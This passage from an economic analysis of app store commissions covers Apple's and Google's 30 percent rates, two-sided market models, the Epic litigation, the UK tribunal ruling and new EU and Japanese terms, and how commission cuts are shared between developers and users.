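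Even so, consumers probably gain a great deal from smartphones. Maps, cameras, messaging and constant access to information are useful to billions of people, and competition among free apps prevents most developers from charging for them. But no available estimate of these gains is precise enough to calculate how the total value is split between consumers and Apple.

### The ledger

The table gives the main figures, with the type of measure beside each one. Rows with different measures should not be added together.

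| Recipient | Measure | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone revenue | $254.1 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Evans |
| Apple | Gross profit on all products | $109 billion, 40% margin | Nine months to June 2026 | Apple |
| Apple | Gross profit on all services | $70 billion, 76% margin | Nine months to June 2026 | Apple |
| Apple | Share of phone makers' operating profit | 85% | 2022 | Counterpoint Research |
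| Apple | App Store operating margin | Over 75% | Fiscal 2018 and 2019 | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| Apple | Payments from Google for default search | About $20 billion | 2022 | *United States v. Google* |
| Apple | Commission on sales in the Analysis Group study | Under $43 billion, under 3% of sales | 2025 | Calculated from Burley and colleagues |
| Google | Google Play operating income | $7 billion, 62% margin | 2019 | Lawsuit by Utah and other states |
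| Companies selling through iPhone and iPad apps | Sales | $1,437 billion | 2025 | Burley and colleagues |
| Top 1% of earning publishers | Share of consumer spending in both stores | 93% | Third quarter of 2019 | Sensor Tower |
| Meta | Operating profit | $69.4 billion, 42% margin | 2024 | Company accounts |
| Uber | Operating profit | $2.8 billion, 6% margin | 2024 | Company accounts |
| TSMC | Operating margin | Nearly 46% | 2024 | Company accounts |
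| Hon Hai | Operating margin | About 3% | 2024 | Company accounts |
| Consumers | Median payment needed to give up digital maps | $3,648 a year | 2017 | Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers |

Two companies earned the great majority of the profit from owning the platforms, and Apple made much of its share by selling phones and charging Google for access to the people who owned them. Companies that built on the platforms also earned large profits. Meta's operating profit in 2024 alone was greater than the most that Apple could have collected in commission on the sales in the 2025 study. But these profits were spread very unevenly, and the hundreds of thousands of companies that could reach iPhone owners had far from equal chances of earning them.

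## Why app stores could charge 30 percent

### The origin of the rate

Apple announced its 30 percent commission in March 2008, four months before the App Store opened. Steve Jobs told developers that Apple would keep its share "to pay for running the app store", according to a live transcript on the news site iClarified. Developers could set their own prices and keep the other 70 percent (Apple, 2008). Fortune's *Apple ships beta version of iPhone SDK* (2008) reported that Apple would also cover credit card and hosting costs and distribute free apps at no charge, but would charge every developer a $99 fee.

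Apple set its 30 percent commission by looking at what other software distributors charged, not at the cost of running a store. At the Epic trial, the Apple executive Philip Schiller testified that other software stores charged the same rate, such as Steam, which sells computer games, and Handango, an earlier store for mobile software. Eddy Cue, who set the rate with Steve Jobs, said they had looked at boxed software, where distribution took 40 to 50 percent of the price. They hoped that a much lower rate would attract developers.

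Developers seem to have accepted the split. A post from the day of the announcement, reprinted in Daring Fireball's *From the DF Archive* (2021), called it steep but found developers mostly positive, because they expected to make up the difference in volume. The blogger later admitted that he had not foreseen how badly free apps would hurt the market for paid ones. There were signs of this in the store's first month, when Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *Steve Jobs*, reported more than 60 million downloads but only about $30 million in revenue, or 50 cents per download. Apple's share was about $9 million.

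Google adopted the same split but gave most of the 30 percent to mobile carriers. Google (2008) told Android developers that the money would go to carriers and billing costs and that Google would take no percentage. According to documents from Epic's later lawsuit against Google, described by Android Authority, carriers received 25 percent of each sale and Google received 5 percent, which it described internally as a small charge for handling and billing. Fortune's *Android Market purchases soon billable to more carriers* (2010) suggested that this income gave carriers another reason to offer Android phones. By 2019, Google Play was earning Google billions of dollars in operating profit.

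Apple's commission first applied to paid downloads, then to digital purchases inside apps and, from 2011, to recurring subscriptions. Physical goods and advertising were exempt, and 83 percent of the apps downloaded at least once in fiscal 2019 were free and produced no commission. Where the commission did apply, it was hard to avoid, because Apple required apps to use its payment system and barred them from including a button or link to another way of paying.

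Apple has argued that it set the rate under competition in 2008 and has not raised it since. But in 2008 a developer could ignore the iPhone without losing much, and ten years later few could. Other stores' advertised rates are also a poor guide to what developers paid. The court in Epic's case noted in its 2021 ruling that large developers often negotiated lower rates, in a passage quoted by TweakTown's *Apple's 30% App Store commission is 'supracompetitive,' court declares*. Amazon's app store advertised 30 percent but collected 18.1 percent on average, while Apple offered nearly everyone the same terms.

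The commission also doesn't look much like a fee for finding customers. An internal Apple presentation from 2019–2020 showed that 41 percent of the store's monthly billings came from apps people had downloaded more than 180 days earlier. Apple conceded in the same presentation that developers were almost entirely responsible for keeping those customers.

### Charging two groups of customers

An app store serves both phone owners and developers, and it can charge either group or both. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, showed why the division of the charge matters as well as the total. In their basic model, a platform charges buyers p_B and sellers p_S for each transaction, which costs the platform c. Its profit is

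(p_B + p_S − c) × D_B(p_B) × D_S(p_S),

where D_B and D_S are the numbers of buyers and sellers willing to take part at those prices. The model multiplies the two numbers because every transaction needs one of each.

Suppose buyer demand is D_B = 10 − p_B, seller demand is D_S = 5 − p_S, and transactions cost the platform nothing. The platform then makes the most profit by charging buyers $5 and sellers nothing, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 transactions and a profit of $125, all of it from buyers. If it charged buyers $4 and sellers $1, it would still collect $5 per transaction, but there would be only 6 × 4 = 24 transactions and a profit of $120.

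Platforms have divided their charges between users and developers in different ways. Rochet and Tirole's examples include makers of games consoles, which sold the consoles at little or no profit and charged game developers, and makers of operating systems for personal computers, which charged users and gave developers cheap tools and support. Apple made money from both users and developers, earning a large margin on the phone and taking 30 percent of digital sales. To explain how it could do this while competing with Android, economists look at how many platforms users and developers each use.

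### One phone per person, two stores per app

Most people own one phone, but most successful app companies publish on both iOS and Android. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Armstrong and Wright found in *Two-sided Markets, Competitive Bottlenecks and Exclusive Contracts* that it arises when sellers regard the platforms as interchangeable but buyers prefer one over the other. The platforms then compete for buyers, subsidising them if necessary, and barely compete for sellers. In the model, sellers keep none of the gains from trade.

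Suppose an app has 600 paying customers on iPhones and 400 on Android phones, and each spends $10 a year. At a 30 percent commission, the developer receives $4,200 from Apple's store and $2,800 from Google's. If Google cut its commission to 10 percent, the developer would receive $3,600 from Google's store. But the developer would still lose $4,200 a year by leaving Apple's store, so Apple has no need to match the cut.

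Most popular apps are in both Apple's and Google's stores. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimated in 2022 that about 85 percent of the top 5,000 apps on each store were also on the other (quoted in Jeon and Rey, 2024, *Platform Competition and App Development*). The Dutch competition authority had found that app availability did not affect people's choice between an iPhone and an Android phone, because both had all the popular apps. If nearly every important app will come to both stores anyway, a store gains very little by lowering its commission, although Google told the Dutch authority that app stores use their commissions to compete for apps.

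The developer of a popular enough app could, in principle, threaten to leave an app store unless it lowered its commission. Epic came close to testing this in August 2020, when it added its own payment option to *Fortnite* in breach of Apple's rules. Apple removed the game within hours, and it was still missing from the App Store when the court ruled 13 months later. If Epic could not force Apple to lower its commission with *Fortnite*, few other developers could have.

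The bottleneck theory has limits. Belleflamme and Peitz (2018) compared markets in which both groups use one platform with markets in which one group can use several. They found that the group that can use several is sometimes better off as a result, contrary to what economists had usually assumed. A developer benefits from being able to sell on both systems, even if this weakens its position with each.

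China has far more competition between phone platforms than Europe or the United States, and its commissions have been higher. Google Play is not available there, and Apple has less than a fifth of the market. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Huawei sell phones based on Android, and each runs its own store. According to a 2020 Bloomberg report cited by Jeon and Rey, these companies charged developers 50 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, since the Chinese market differs in many other ways and the figure is several years old. But it fits the theory, because a developer who wants to reach Xiaomi's customers gains little from the existence of Oppo's store.

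### How a commission affects the price of an app

It seems natural to assume that developers add the commission to their prices, but for a digital product that costs nothing to supply, they have no reason to. Suppose an app sells q = 100 − 10p copies at price p, each copy costs the developer c to supply, and the store takes a share t of the price. The developer's profit, before the cost of creating the app, is

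[(1 − t)p − c] × (100 − 10p).

Taking out the factor (1 − t) gives

(1 − t) × [p − c/(1 − t)] × (100 − 10p).

The commission therefore has two effects. It shrinks the whole profit by the factor (1 − t), which does not change the best price, and it makes each copy seem to cost c/(1 − t) instead of c. The most profitable price is

p = [10 + c/(1 − t)] / 2.

If c is zero, the last term disappears and the best price is $5 whatever the commission. If c is $2 per copy, a 30 percent commission raises the effective cost to about $2.86 and the best price from $6 to about $6.43.

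| Cost per copy | Commission rate | Price | Copies sold | Revenue | Paid to the store | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $5.00 | 50 | $250 | $0 | $250 |
| $0 | 30% | $5.00 | 50 | $250 | $75 | $175 |
| $2 | 0% | $6.00 | 40 | $240 | $0 | $160 |
| $2 | 30% | $6.43 | 35.7 | $230 | $69 | $89 |

The first result holds for any demand curve, not just a straight line. A developer with no cost per copy chooses the price that brings in the most revenue, and that price is the same whether the developer keeps 70 percent of the revenue or all of it.

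Even in the $2 case, customers bear only 22 percent of the commission, since the store takes about $1.93 per copy and the price rises by 43 cents. Apple's rules could reduce that share further, because at the time of the trial prices had to end in 99 cents. A developer choosing between $5.99 and $6.99 would earn slightly more at $5.99, so the commission would not change the price.

In 2020, Epic gave players a 20 percent discount for paying it directly. Apple's option was still on the screen, so Epic had to persuade players to switch, and a discount was the obvious way to do that. The discount therefore does not show that Epic would have cut its prices if Apple had simply lowered the commission.

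The commission has a larger effect on which apps get made. Suppose the costless app in the table would take $200 to develop. It would earn $250 without a commission but only $175 with it, so nobody makes it, and customers lose an app worth $125 more to them than they would have paid. This loss doesn't show up as a higher price. Brent Simmons, who develops apps for Apple's devices, said in testimony to Congress that developers decide against apps they would have made if the business were more profitable.

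The commission hurts companies with high running costs most, because it is a share of revenue rather than profit. In the table, it reduces profit by 30 percent for the app that costs nothing to supply and by 44 percent for the app that costs $2 a copy. If a copy cost $7 or more to supply, the developer could not make a profit at any price, since no customer will pay more than $10 and the developer keeps only 70 percent. Apple lost so little by exempting companies such as Uber partly because they could hardly have paid 30 percent.

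### The argument that commissions make phones cheaper

Apple's defenders point out that Apple also sets the price of the phone. Apple earns more from phone owners who spend money on apps, so it has a reason to charge less for phones to win those customers. If regulators reduce the commission, that reason weakens and phones become more expensive.

Etro (2021), in *Device-funded vs ad-funded platforms*, worked this out for two platforms modelled on Apple's and Google's. The device-funded platform makes its own phones and earns its profit by selling them. The ad-funded platform gives its software to competing manufacturers, who sell phones at cost, and earns its profit from advertising. In the simpler version of the model, the price of the device-funded platform's phone is

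P = h + (1 + Δ − T)/2,

where h is the cost of making the phone, Δ is how much more its app store is worth to a user than the rival's, and T is the commission it expects to collect per phone. If T rises by $10 and Δ stays the same, the phone becomes $5 cheaper. The platform's profit also rises with Δ + T, the same sum that determines how well off consumers are. So the commission that is best for the platform's owner is also best for consumers, and forcing it down makes them worse off.

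Google's ad-funded platform cannot return the commission to users through lower prices. Its phones already sell at cost and Google has no price of its own to cut, so its users lose. iPhone buyers lose too, because Apple can charge more when its rival is less attractive. On this account Google's commission is harder to justify than Apple's, although regulators have usually treated the two together. In Android's early years carriers received most of the commission and may have passed some of it on through cheaper phones, but that argument weakened once Google kept more of the money.

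Etro discloses that he was consulting for Apple in an antitrust investigation and had its financial support. But his paper is less favourable to Apple than its summary suggests. In a rough calculation with plausible figures, the best commission is just under 15 percent, half of Apple's standard rate. When Etro assumes instead that some customers value apps more than others, Apple sets the commission too high for consumers, because the commission lets it charge keen users more. The argument also requires people to consider their future spending on apps when they choose a phone. If they consider only part of it, Apple sets a higher rate than is good for them.

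A more serious limitation is that Etro's model assumes a fixed set of apps. The previous example suggests that the main harm from a commission on digital goods is that some apps never get made, and this harm falls outside the model. Etro acknowledges that a platform would have another reason to keep its commission low if new apps could enter the market.

In *App Platform Model*, Anderson and Bedre Defolie (2025) include the developer's decision whether to make an app. They study a single platform that sets a device price and a commission. Apps differ in quality, and people differ in how much they care about it. Each developer decides by comparing the expected income with a fixed cost. Supplying another copy costs nothing, so the commission again has no effect on app prices.

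They find that the platform charges too much for the phone and takes too high a commission from apps, so fewer people and apps take part than would be best for either group. Every buyer pays the same price for the phone, so that price has to suit the buyer who is only just willing to pay it. More apps would benefit the keenest users much more than that buyer, but the platform cannot charge them more for the phone, so it gives their extra benefit too little weight.

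Anderson and Bedre Defolie show that capping the commission can leave some consumers worse off. A cap brings in more apps, which makes the phone more attractive, so the platform raises the phone's price. Some people then stop buying it. Keen users still gain, because the additional apps are worth more to them than the price increase, but others lose. When people's interest in quality and the quality of apps are both spread evenly over a range, consumers as a group are worse off.

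Solving the model with the values in Anderson and Bedre Defolie's charts gives a commission of about 15 percent without regulation. If a regulator set the commission to zero, the share of potential apps that developers make would rise from 50 to 56 percent. The phone's price would rise by about 17 percent, the share of people who buy one would fall from 60 to 56 percent, and consumers' total benefit would fall by about 6 percent. These values are illustrations rather than estimates for any real phone, and consumers' total benefit could rise with a different mix of people. In the same evenly spread case, a cap on the phone's price would help consumers and harm developers.

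The two models therefore support part of Apple's defence. Phone prices and commissions are linked, so a regulator who looks only at the commission may overestimate how much consumers will gain from a cut. But this link does not show that 30 percent was the right level, and Anderson and Bedre Defolie's model implies that an unregulated commission is too high.

Apple's accounts suggest that the effect on phone prices would be modest. Commission on the 2025 sales in the Analysis Group study was at most $43 billion, about 17 percent of a year's iPhone revenue. If Apple lost half of that commission and recovered half of the loss from phone buyers, as in Etro's formula, iPhone prices would rise by about 4 percent. The gains and losses would also fall on different people, because most commission comes from games, whereas a cheaper phone benefits everyone who buys one.

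### Whether more platforms would help

If the bottleneck exists because each platform controls its own users, adding platforms will not remove it. Jeon and Rey argue that competition between platforms can even raise commissions.

In Jeon and Rey's model, the platforms first set their commissions, developers then decide which apps to make, and finally the platforms compete on phone prices. Each app gives the average phone owner a benefit s beyond its price and earns revenue π per owner, of which the platform takes a share a. A platform with y apps therefore gains (s + aπ)y from each customer it wins. They call this amount a subsidy because a platform that gains more from each customer will charge less for its phones.

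Suppose a developer who has made an app for one system can easily adapt it for the other. When Apple raises its commission, some developers give up on their apps altogether, and Android loses those apps too. Google then gains less from each customer and competes less hard on price, which benefits Apple. Google has the same incentive to raise its commission, so both companies set commissions higher than would be best for consumers and end up with fewer apps.

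If development costs are spread evenly over a range, the best commission for consumers is

(π − s)/(2π),

and the commission under competition is higher by

α(π + s)/(2π),

where α is the share of developers who can serve both systems for the cost of one. The costless app in the earlier table brings in $250 and is worth $125 more to its customers than they pay, so π is twice s. The best commission for consumers is then 25 percent. Competition raises it to 40 percent if a fifth of developers can serve both systems in this way, and to 100 percent if all of them can, at which point nobody makes apps. A single company that owned both platforms would choose 25 percent, because it would bear the whole cost of driving apps away.

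The model is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than for predicting exact percentages. If 85 percent of developers could serve both systems for the cost of one, the formula would give a commission of almost 90 percent, far above anything Apple or Google has charged. In practice, publishing on both systems is not free, and the platforms had other reasons to keep commissions down, such as lawsuits and the need to keep developers interested. The model also implies that commissions rise further as the number of platforms grows, which is how Jeon and Rey interpret the Chinese figures, and that making apps easier to move between systems could raise commissions.

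Jeon and Rey find that the results also hold when a platform charges a price per unit, which is closer to the metered charges of AI companies, but not when it charges developers a fixed fee.

### Rival stores on the same phone

Jeon and Rey see more promise in letting several stores compete on the same phone, as long as regulators supervise the terms on which rival stores get access. Developers could then reach iPhone owners without going through Apple's store.

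In a preliminary paper, *App Store Competition*, Llanes and Madio (2025) doubt that this would be enough. In their model, one store comes with the phone and the other takes some effort to install. Customers will install the second store only if it has lower prices or something the first one lacks. A lower commission does not necessarily lower prices, for the reason given above, and it can even raise them if developers also earn money from advertising.

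In the earlier formula, $1 of advertising revenue per customer, on which no store takes a commission, has the same effect as a cost of minus $1. The best price is then about $4.29 in a store that charges 30 percent and $4.44 in a store that charges 10 percent. The higher commission reduces what the developer keeps from sales but not from advertising, so the developer cuts the price to attract more viewers. But if a developer charged more in the 10 percent store, every customer would buy from the 30 percent store. Developers therefore set the same price in both, customers have no reason to install the second store, and the first store can charge as high a commission as if it had no rival.

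An exclusive game or another attraction could bring customers to the new store, but Llanes and Madio find that the average commission may not fall even then. They expect better results when developers can sell to customers outside any store. In their model, this benefits developers and consumers and puts pressure on the original store's commission.

Anderson and Bedre Defolie's model gives a simple limit on the commission in a related case, where developers can offer their own payment method. If a customer would pay up to k to avoid the inconvenience of paying outside the store, and the app's usual price is p, the store cannot charge more than k/(k + p) without losing the sale. For a $4 purchase and $1 of inconvenience, the limit is 20 percent. Each extra warning screen or form raises k, and so raises the commission the store can charge, which gives a platform owner a strong reason to make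 other ways of paying awkward.

Running costs also give customers a reason to switch to rival stores. Llanes and Madio find that when serving a customer costs more than the customer brings in from advertising, prices rise with the commission again, and developers no longer want to charge the same price in every store. They mention apps built on AI as an example, because developers pay for computing each time someone uses one. With a cost of $2 per copy, the best price is $6.43 in the store that charges 30 percent and $6.11 in the store that charges 10 percent.

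## What happened when commissions were cut or bypassed

The argument that platform owners can take much of the profit depends on app companies being unable to bypass them. Since 2020, Apple has halved its commission for most developers, and courts and regulators in several countries have made Apple and Google allow other payment methods. Because the phones and stores changed little when the terms did, any fall in Apple's income after a change of terms gives a rough measure of how much Apple had earned by controlling access.

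### The 15 percent rate for small developers

In November 2020, Apple announced that developers earning up to $1 million a year from the App Store would pay 15 percent instead of 30. Tim Cook testified at the Epic trial that the pandemic had prompted the cut. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told him it looked more like a response to investigations and lawsuits than to competition.

When Apple cut its commission from 30 to 15 percent for qualifying developers, a developer with $100,000 of sales kept $85,000 instead of $70,000, an increase of 21 percent. Sensor Tower estimated that these developers produced less than 5 percent of store revenue, so halving their rate reduced Apple's commission income by at most 2.5 percent. In 2021 Google went further and charged every developer 15 percent on the first $1 million of annual sales. A company with $10 million of annual sales saved $150,000 a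 year on Google Play and nothing on the App Store.

Users probably saw few price cuts on apps that cost nothing to supply, but they could still gain from new apps. With a 15 percent commission, the developer in the earlier example would keep $212.50 from the app that cost $200 to develop, so the app would be worth making.

Apple's lower rate for small developers is weak evidence of how much its control was worth, because the companies that paid most of the commission still could not avoid paying it. The American litigation over links was a much better test.

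### The 2021 injunction and the 27 percent fee

In her 2021 ruling, Judge Gonzalez Rogers left the 30 percent commission in place, but she found that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by preventing developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. Her injunction required Apple to let developers include "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other payment systems. It covered every developer in the US App Store and took effect in January 2024, after appeals.

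Apple's preparations are unusually well documented because the judge later ordered it to produce internal papers. Her findings appear in the appendix to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its request for a Supreme Court hearing. In May 2023, Apple's managers compared two plans. Apple could charge nothing on purchases made through links but restrict the links' placement and appearance, or it could drop most of the restrictions and charge 27 percent.

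Apple forecast that commission-free links to outside payment pages would cost it hundreds of millions to billions of dollars if 10 to 25 percent of customers used them. With a 27 percent fee, it expected to lose only tens of millions, because the links might attract only the largest developers. The exact figures are secret. Apple made these forecasts for its own use rather than for a court, so they are good evidence of what it thought its control over payments was worth.

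Apple then adopted the fee from one plan and the restrictions from the other. The fee was 27 percent, which was Apple's usual commission minus 3 points for the cost of processing payments. The dating company Bumble had already told Apple that its payment costs were well above 3 percent, and Apple's own estimates supported this. A developer who used a link would therefore pay more in total than one who stayed with Apple's system. Apple also knew that roughly one developer had signed up for similar terms across the Netherlands and South Korea by October 2022.

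The restrictions made links even less attractive. Developers could place a link on only one page of an app, and that page could not be one where customers were about to buy something. Customers who tapped the link saw a full-page warning and then had to log in again on the developer's website. Apple's staff chose the phrase "external website" for the warning because it sounded scary. Apple also calculated what share of customers would have to abandon their purchases before links left developers worse off.

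### Contempt and the appeals

In April 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for wilfully violating the injunction. She found that Cook had sided with the chief financial officer, Luca Maestri, who supported the fee, over Philip Schiller, who opposed it. She also found that a finance executive had lied under oath, and she asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal charges. From then on, Apple could not charge any fee on purchases outside an app. *Fortnite* returned to the US App Store the following month.

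A federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but told the judge to reconsider the complete ban on fees (Nylen and Sisco, 2025, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*). The appeals judges compared Apple's fee to Maryland's tax on the national bank two centuries earlier, which the Supreme Court struck down because a power to tax can be a power to destroy. They agreed that 27 percent was high enough to prevent developers from using links, but held that a permanent ban on every fee was a punishment rather than a way to make Apple obey the order.

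The appeals court also suggested how to set a lawful fee. Apple could recover costs that were "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling links and receive some compensation for the intellectual property that links use directly. It could not charge for security and privacy features, or collect any fee until the district court approved one.

The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal. It will hear argument on 11 January 2027 and consider only the standard for contempt, according to the docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). Apple contends that a court cannot punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct in question. The injunction does not mention commissions. Spotify and Microsoft have also sided with Epic, according to Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026).

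If Apple wins, it may escape the contempt finding without settling how much it can charge. The appeals court said the fee proceedings would probably be much the same either way, in a passage Epic relied on and 9to5Mac quoted.

### The fee Apple proposed in 2026

Apple proposed new fees on 13 August 2026, after the Supreme Court refused to pause the district court's proceedings. MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside* (2026) lists a standard rate of 15 percent, a rate of 10 percent for subscription renewals and apps in certain partner programmes, and a rate of 5 percent for small developers. A fee based only on Apple's direct costs would be zero, and Apple argues that this would ignore the value of its tools and store.

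The main dispute is whether those costs limit the fee. Judge Gonzalez Rogers described her task as setting a fee that covers the necessary costs "but no more". Apple (2026) replied that the appeals court had offered this only as a possible approach. Epic told 9to5Mac (2026) that the proposed fees were far outside the appeals court's guidance. The two sides were still litigating in the lower court in early November, according to AppleInsider's *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027* (2026).

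A simple formula shows what the different fees mean for developers. Let t be the commission on purchases inside the app, f the fee on linked purchases and c the cost of taking payment elsewhere, all as shares of the price. A developer who sends customers to a website comes out ahead if the share of buyers who give up on the way is less than

1 − (1 − t)/(1 − f − c).

The table assumes that outside payment costs 5 percent, that the price is the same in both places, and that customers who give up do not come back and buy inside the app.

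| US terms | Developer keeps from $100 in the app | Developer keeps from $100 through a link | Share of buyers it can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% link fee, from January 2024 | $70 | $68 | None |
| No link fee, since April 2025 | $70 | $95 | 26% |
| Proposed 15% standard fee | $70 | $80 | 12.5% |
| No link fee, small developer | $85 | $95 | 10.5% |
| Proposed 5% fee, small developer | $85 | $90 | 5.6% |

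Payment costs also take a larger share of smaller purchases. A common American card rate is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, which comes to 3.2 percent of a $100 purchase but 5.9 percent of a $10 one. eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases* makes the same point and adds the cost of running the website.

Apple says its expert analysis shows that developers with "the lion's share of App Store revenue" could use links profitably at the proposed rates, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple proposes commissions of up to 15% for off-App Store purchases*. That is plausible for a large game company whose regular players will follow it to a website, but a developer that sells a $5 item to first-time customers could easily lose more in sales than it saved in commission.

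### Apple's income after the change

Early estimates suggest that Apple has lost substantial income. The research firm Appfigures estimates that Apple's US commission revenue has fallen 18 percent since the start of 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's US App Store Commission Revenue Down 18% This Year* (2026). Sensor Tower estimates that US consumers spent 6 percent less through the App Store in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, when spending had grown 9 percent. If spending had grown 9 percent again, it would have been about 16 percent higher than it was.

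Some of that gap may have other causes, such as weaker demand for games. But Sensor Tower attributes much of the slowdown to the court's ruling, and Apple told investors that regulatory changes had begun to slow the growth of its services business.

Appfigures had earlier estimated Apple's US commission at about $10 billion in 2024. If the total was still close to that, an 18 percent fall would cost Apple about $1.8 billion a year. That is within the range Apple forecast for free links in 2023, and a little over 1 percent of its net income.

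The fall may understate the effect of free links. Epic Games (2026) told the appeals court in April that most developers were holding back because they did not know what fee Apple would eventually be allowed to charge. Epic was arguing against a delay and had a reason to stress the harm, but its explanation makes sense, because a company that builds a web checkout and then has to pay 15 percent may not recover what it spent.

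Links can also lead to sales that would not have gone through Apple's system anyway. Before the ruling, Amazon did not sell books in its Kindle app for iPhones, so customers had to find the book in a browser. Within days of the ruling, Amazon added a button that took them to the book's page. This made buying easier and may have increased Amazon's sales, but Apple lost nothing because it had not been earning a commission on those purchases.

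### The British case

A British court has gone further and estimated what Apple would have charged if it had faced competition. The academic Rachael Kent sued on behalf of about 36 million people who had bought apps or digital content on Apple devices. In October 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in her favour. It found that Apple had near-absolute power over the distribution of iPhone apps and the payments made inside them, and had abused this power by shutting out rivals and charging an excessive and unfair price.

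The two-stage test for an unfair price comes from a 1978 European case about bananas. A court first asks whether the difference between the price and the cost of supply is excessive, then whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with the prices of similar products. The tribunal found a large and persistent gap between Apple's commission and its costs. It also found the commission unfair, both in itself and compared with those charged by Steam, the Microsoft Store and the Epic Games Store.

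These are closer matches for the App Store than eBay and Etsy, whose figures Epic's expert used in the American case, because all three sell software. They are still imperfect comparisons. Steam charges 20 to 30 percent, while the Epic Games Store charges 12 percent but was losing money at the time of the American trial. They also sell mainly to computer users, who can install programs from elsewhere. This makes them less like the App Store but also makes them useful, because the tribunal wanted to know what a store would charge if customers had alternatives.

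The tribunal settled on 17.5 percent for distribution and 10 percent for in-app payment services. It treated everything Apple charged above those rates as an overcharge and found that developers had passed half of it on to users. On a £10 purchase inside an app at a 30 percent commission, the overcharge is £2 and Apple owes the user £1, plus interest at 8 percent a year.

Apple argued that competition between phone makers limited its commission, that the average rate had fallen over time, and that its rules protected users' security and privacy. It also argued that competition law could not force it to license its intellectual property to rival stores. The tribunal rejected all four arguments. Apple said it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal.

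### New terms in Europe, Japan and Brazil

Regulators elsewhere have changed Apple's future terms rather than awarding damages. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying and distribute apps outside the App Store. Apple's first terms under the Act included a fee for each installation of a widely used app. In August 2026, Apple announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU, which took effect on 1 October (Apple, 2026).

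| How the customer buys | Standard commission | Reduced commission |
|---|---|---|
| App Store app, Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store app, another payment system inside the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store app, link to a website | 15% | 10% |
| App from another store or the web | 5% | 5% |

The reduced rates apply to small developers, some partner programmes and subscriptions after the first year. If outside payment costs 5 percent, a developer on the standard rate keeps $75 of a $100 sale by using another payment system in its app, compared with $74 through Apple's. If it links to outside payment instead, it keeps $80, so it earns more than with Apple's system as long as it loses less than 7.5 percent of its buyers. A small developer keeps $85 whether it uses Apple's system, another payment system or a link, so it has no financial reason to leave Apple's.

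Developers save more by leaving the App Store altogether, which cuts the standard commission by 21 points. But customers must then install another store or download the app from the web. Llanes and Madio's model suggests they have little reason to do this if the app costs the same in the App Store.

Japan's law on smartphone software took full effect in December 2025. Apple announced standard rates there that were almost the same as its later European ones: 26 percent with Apple's payment system, 21 percent with another, 15 percent for links and 5 percent outside the App Store. That month, Apple settled with Brazil's competition authority and agreed to open the iPhone to other stores and payment methods there too. Appfigures found that App Store revenue had declined in both countries since the changes, according to MacRumors, which does not report by how much.

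### Google's settlement with Epic

Google lost more completely in court than Apple did. In December 2023, a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution and payments on Android, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Google and Epic then settled, agreeing on lower fees and easier access for rival stores. In March 2026, Google announced a standard charge of 20 percent on most digital purchases in newly installed apps, plus another 5 percent in the United States, Britain and Europe if the developer uses Google's payment system.

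A developer who links to a website still owes most of Google's fees. Google charges 20 percent on standard linked purchases, 15 percent for apps in certain programmes and 10 percent on subscriptions, according to an Apple filing that 9to5Mac quotes. The developer avoids Google's 5 percent payment charge but must pay another company about as much to process the payment. The settlement lowered the price of access to Android users but gave developers little reason to bypass Google's payment system.

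Apple argues that its own 15 percent is reasonable because Epic agreed to these rates. The argument has some force, but Epic accepted them as part of a larger deal, and Epic's store may gain more from easier installation on Android phones than it loses in fees on links.

### How much reached users

Developers, users and payment companies divide the commission that Apple loses. For example, a customer who would otherwise have paid inside the app might make a $10 purchase outside it, where we again assume that payment costs 5 percent.

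| Purchase | User pays | Apple receives | Payment company receives | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the app, 30% commission | $10.00 | $3.00 | – | $7.00 |
| Through a link, no fee, same price | $10.00 | $0 | $0.50 | $9.50 |
| Through a link, no fee, 10% discount | $9.00 | $0 | $0.45 | $8.55 |
| Through a link, 15% fee, 10% discount | $9.00 | $1.35 | $0.45 | $7.20 |

If Apple charges no fee on a purchase made through a link and the developer offers no discount, the developer gains $2.50 and the user gains nothing. With a 10 percent discount, the user gets a third of Apple's lost commission and the developer gets just over half. If Apple charged 15 percent, the same discount would leave the developer with only 20 cents more than an ordinary in-app sale. So even when Apple allows links, its fee can remove most of the money available for discounts.

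Available revenue estimates do not show which of these cases is most common. When Sensor Tower reports that App Store spending has fallen, the decline includes both customers who paid full price on a website and those who got a discount.

In November 2025, Analysis Group published an Apple-funded study of prices in the EU that found almost no benefit to consumers from lower commissions. The study examined developers who had moved to Apple's earlier alternative terms, which cut their commission by about 10 percentage points on average. In the three months after the move, these developers kept prices the same or raised them on more than 90 percent of their products. Apple had an interest in this result, since it suggests that regulation benefits developers rather than the public. But the pricing formula also predicts this result for games and other products that cost almost nothing to supply.

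The study is weaker evidence about the long run. Three months may be too short for developers to change prices, especially if they set prices worldwide and only their European commission has fallen. The study also cannot detect apps that a lower commission makes worth developing, and according to the theory, users gain most from those apps.

The British tribunal's finding that developers passed on half of the overcharge is harder to reconcile with the formula. In the earlier example, where no customer would pay more than $10, a developer whose commission falls from 30 to 10 percent passes on half of the saving only if each copy costs about $5.70 to supply. The price then falls from about $9.10 to $8.20. Few games cost anywhere near $5.70 a copy to supply.

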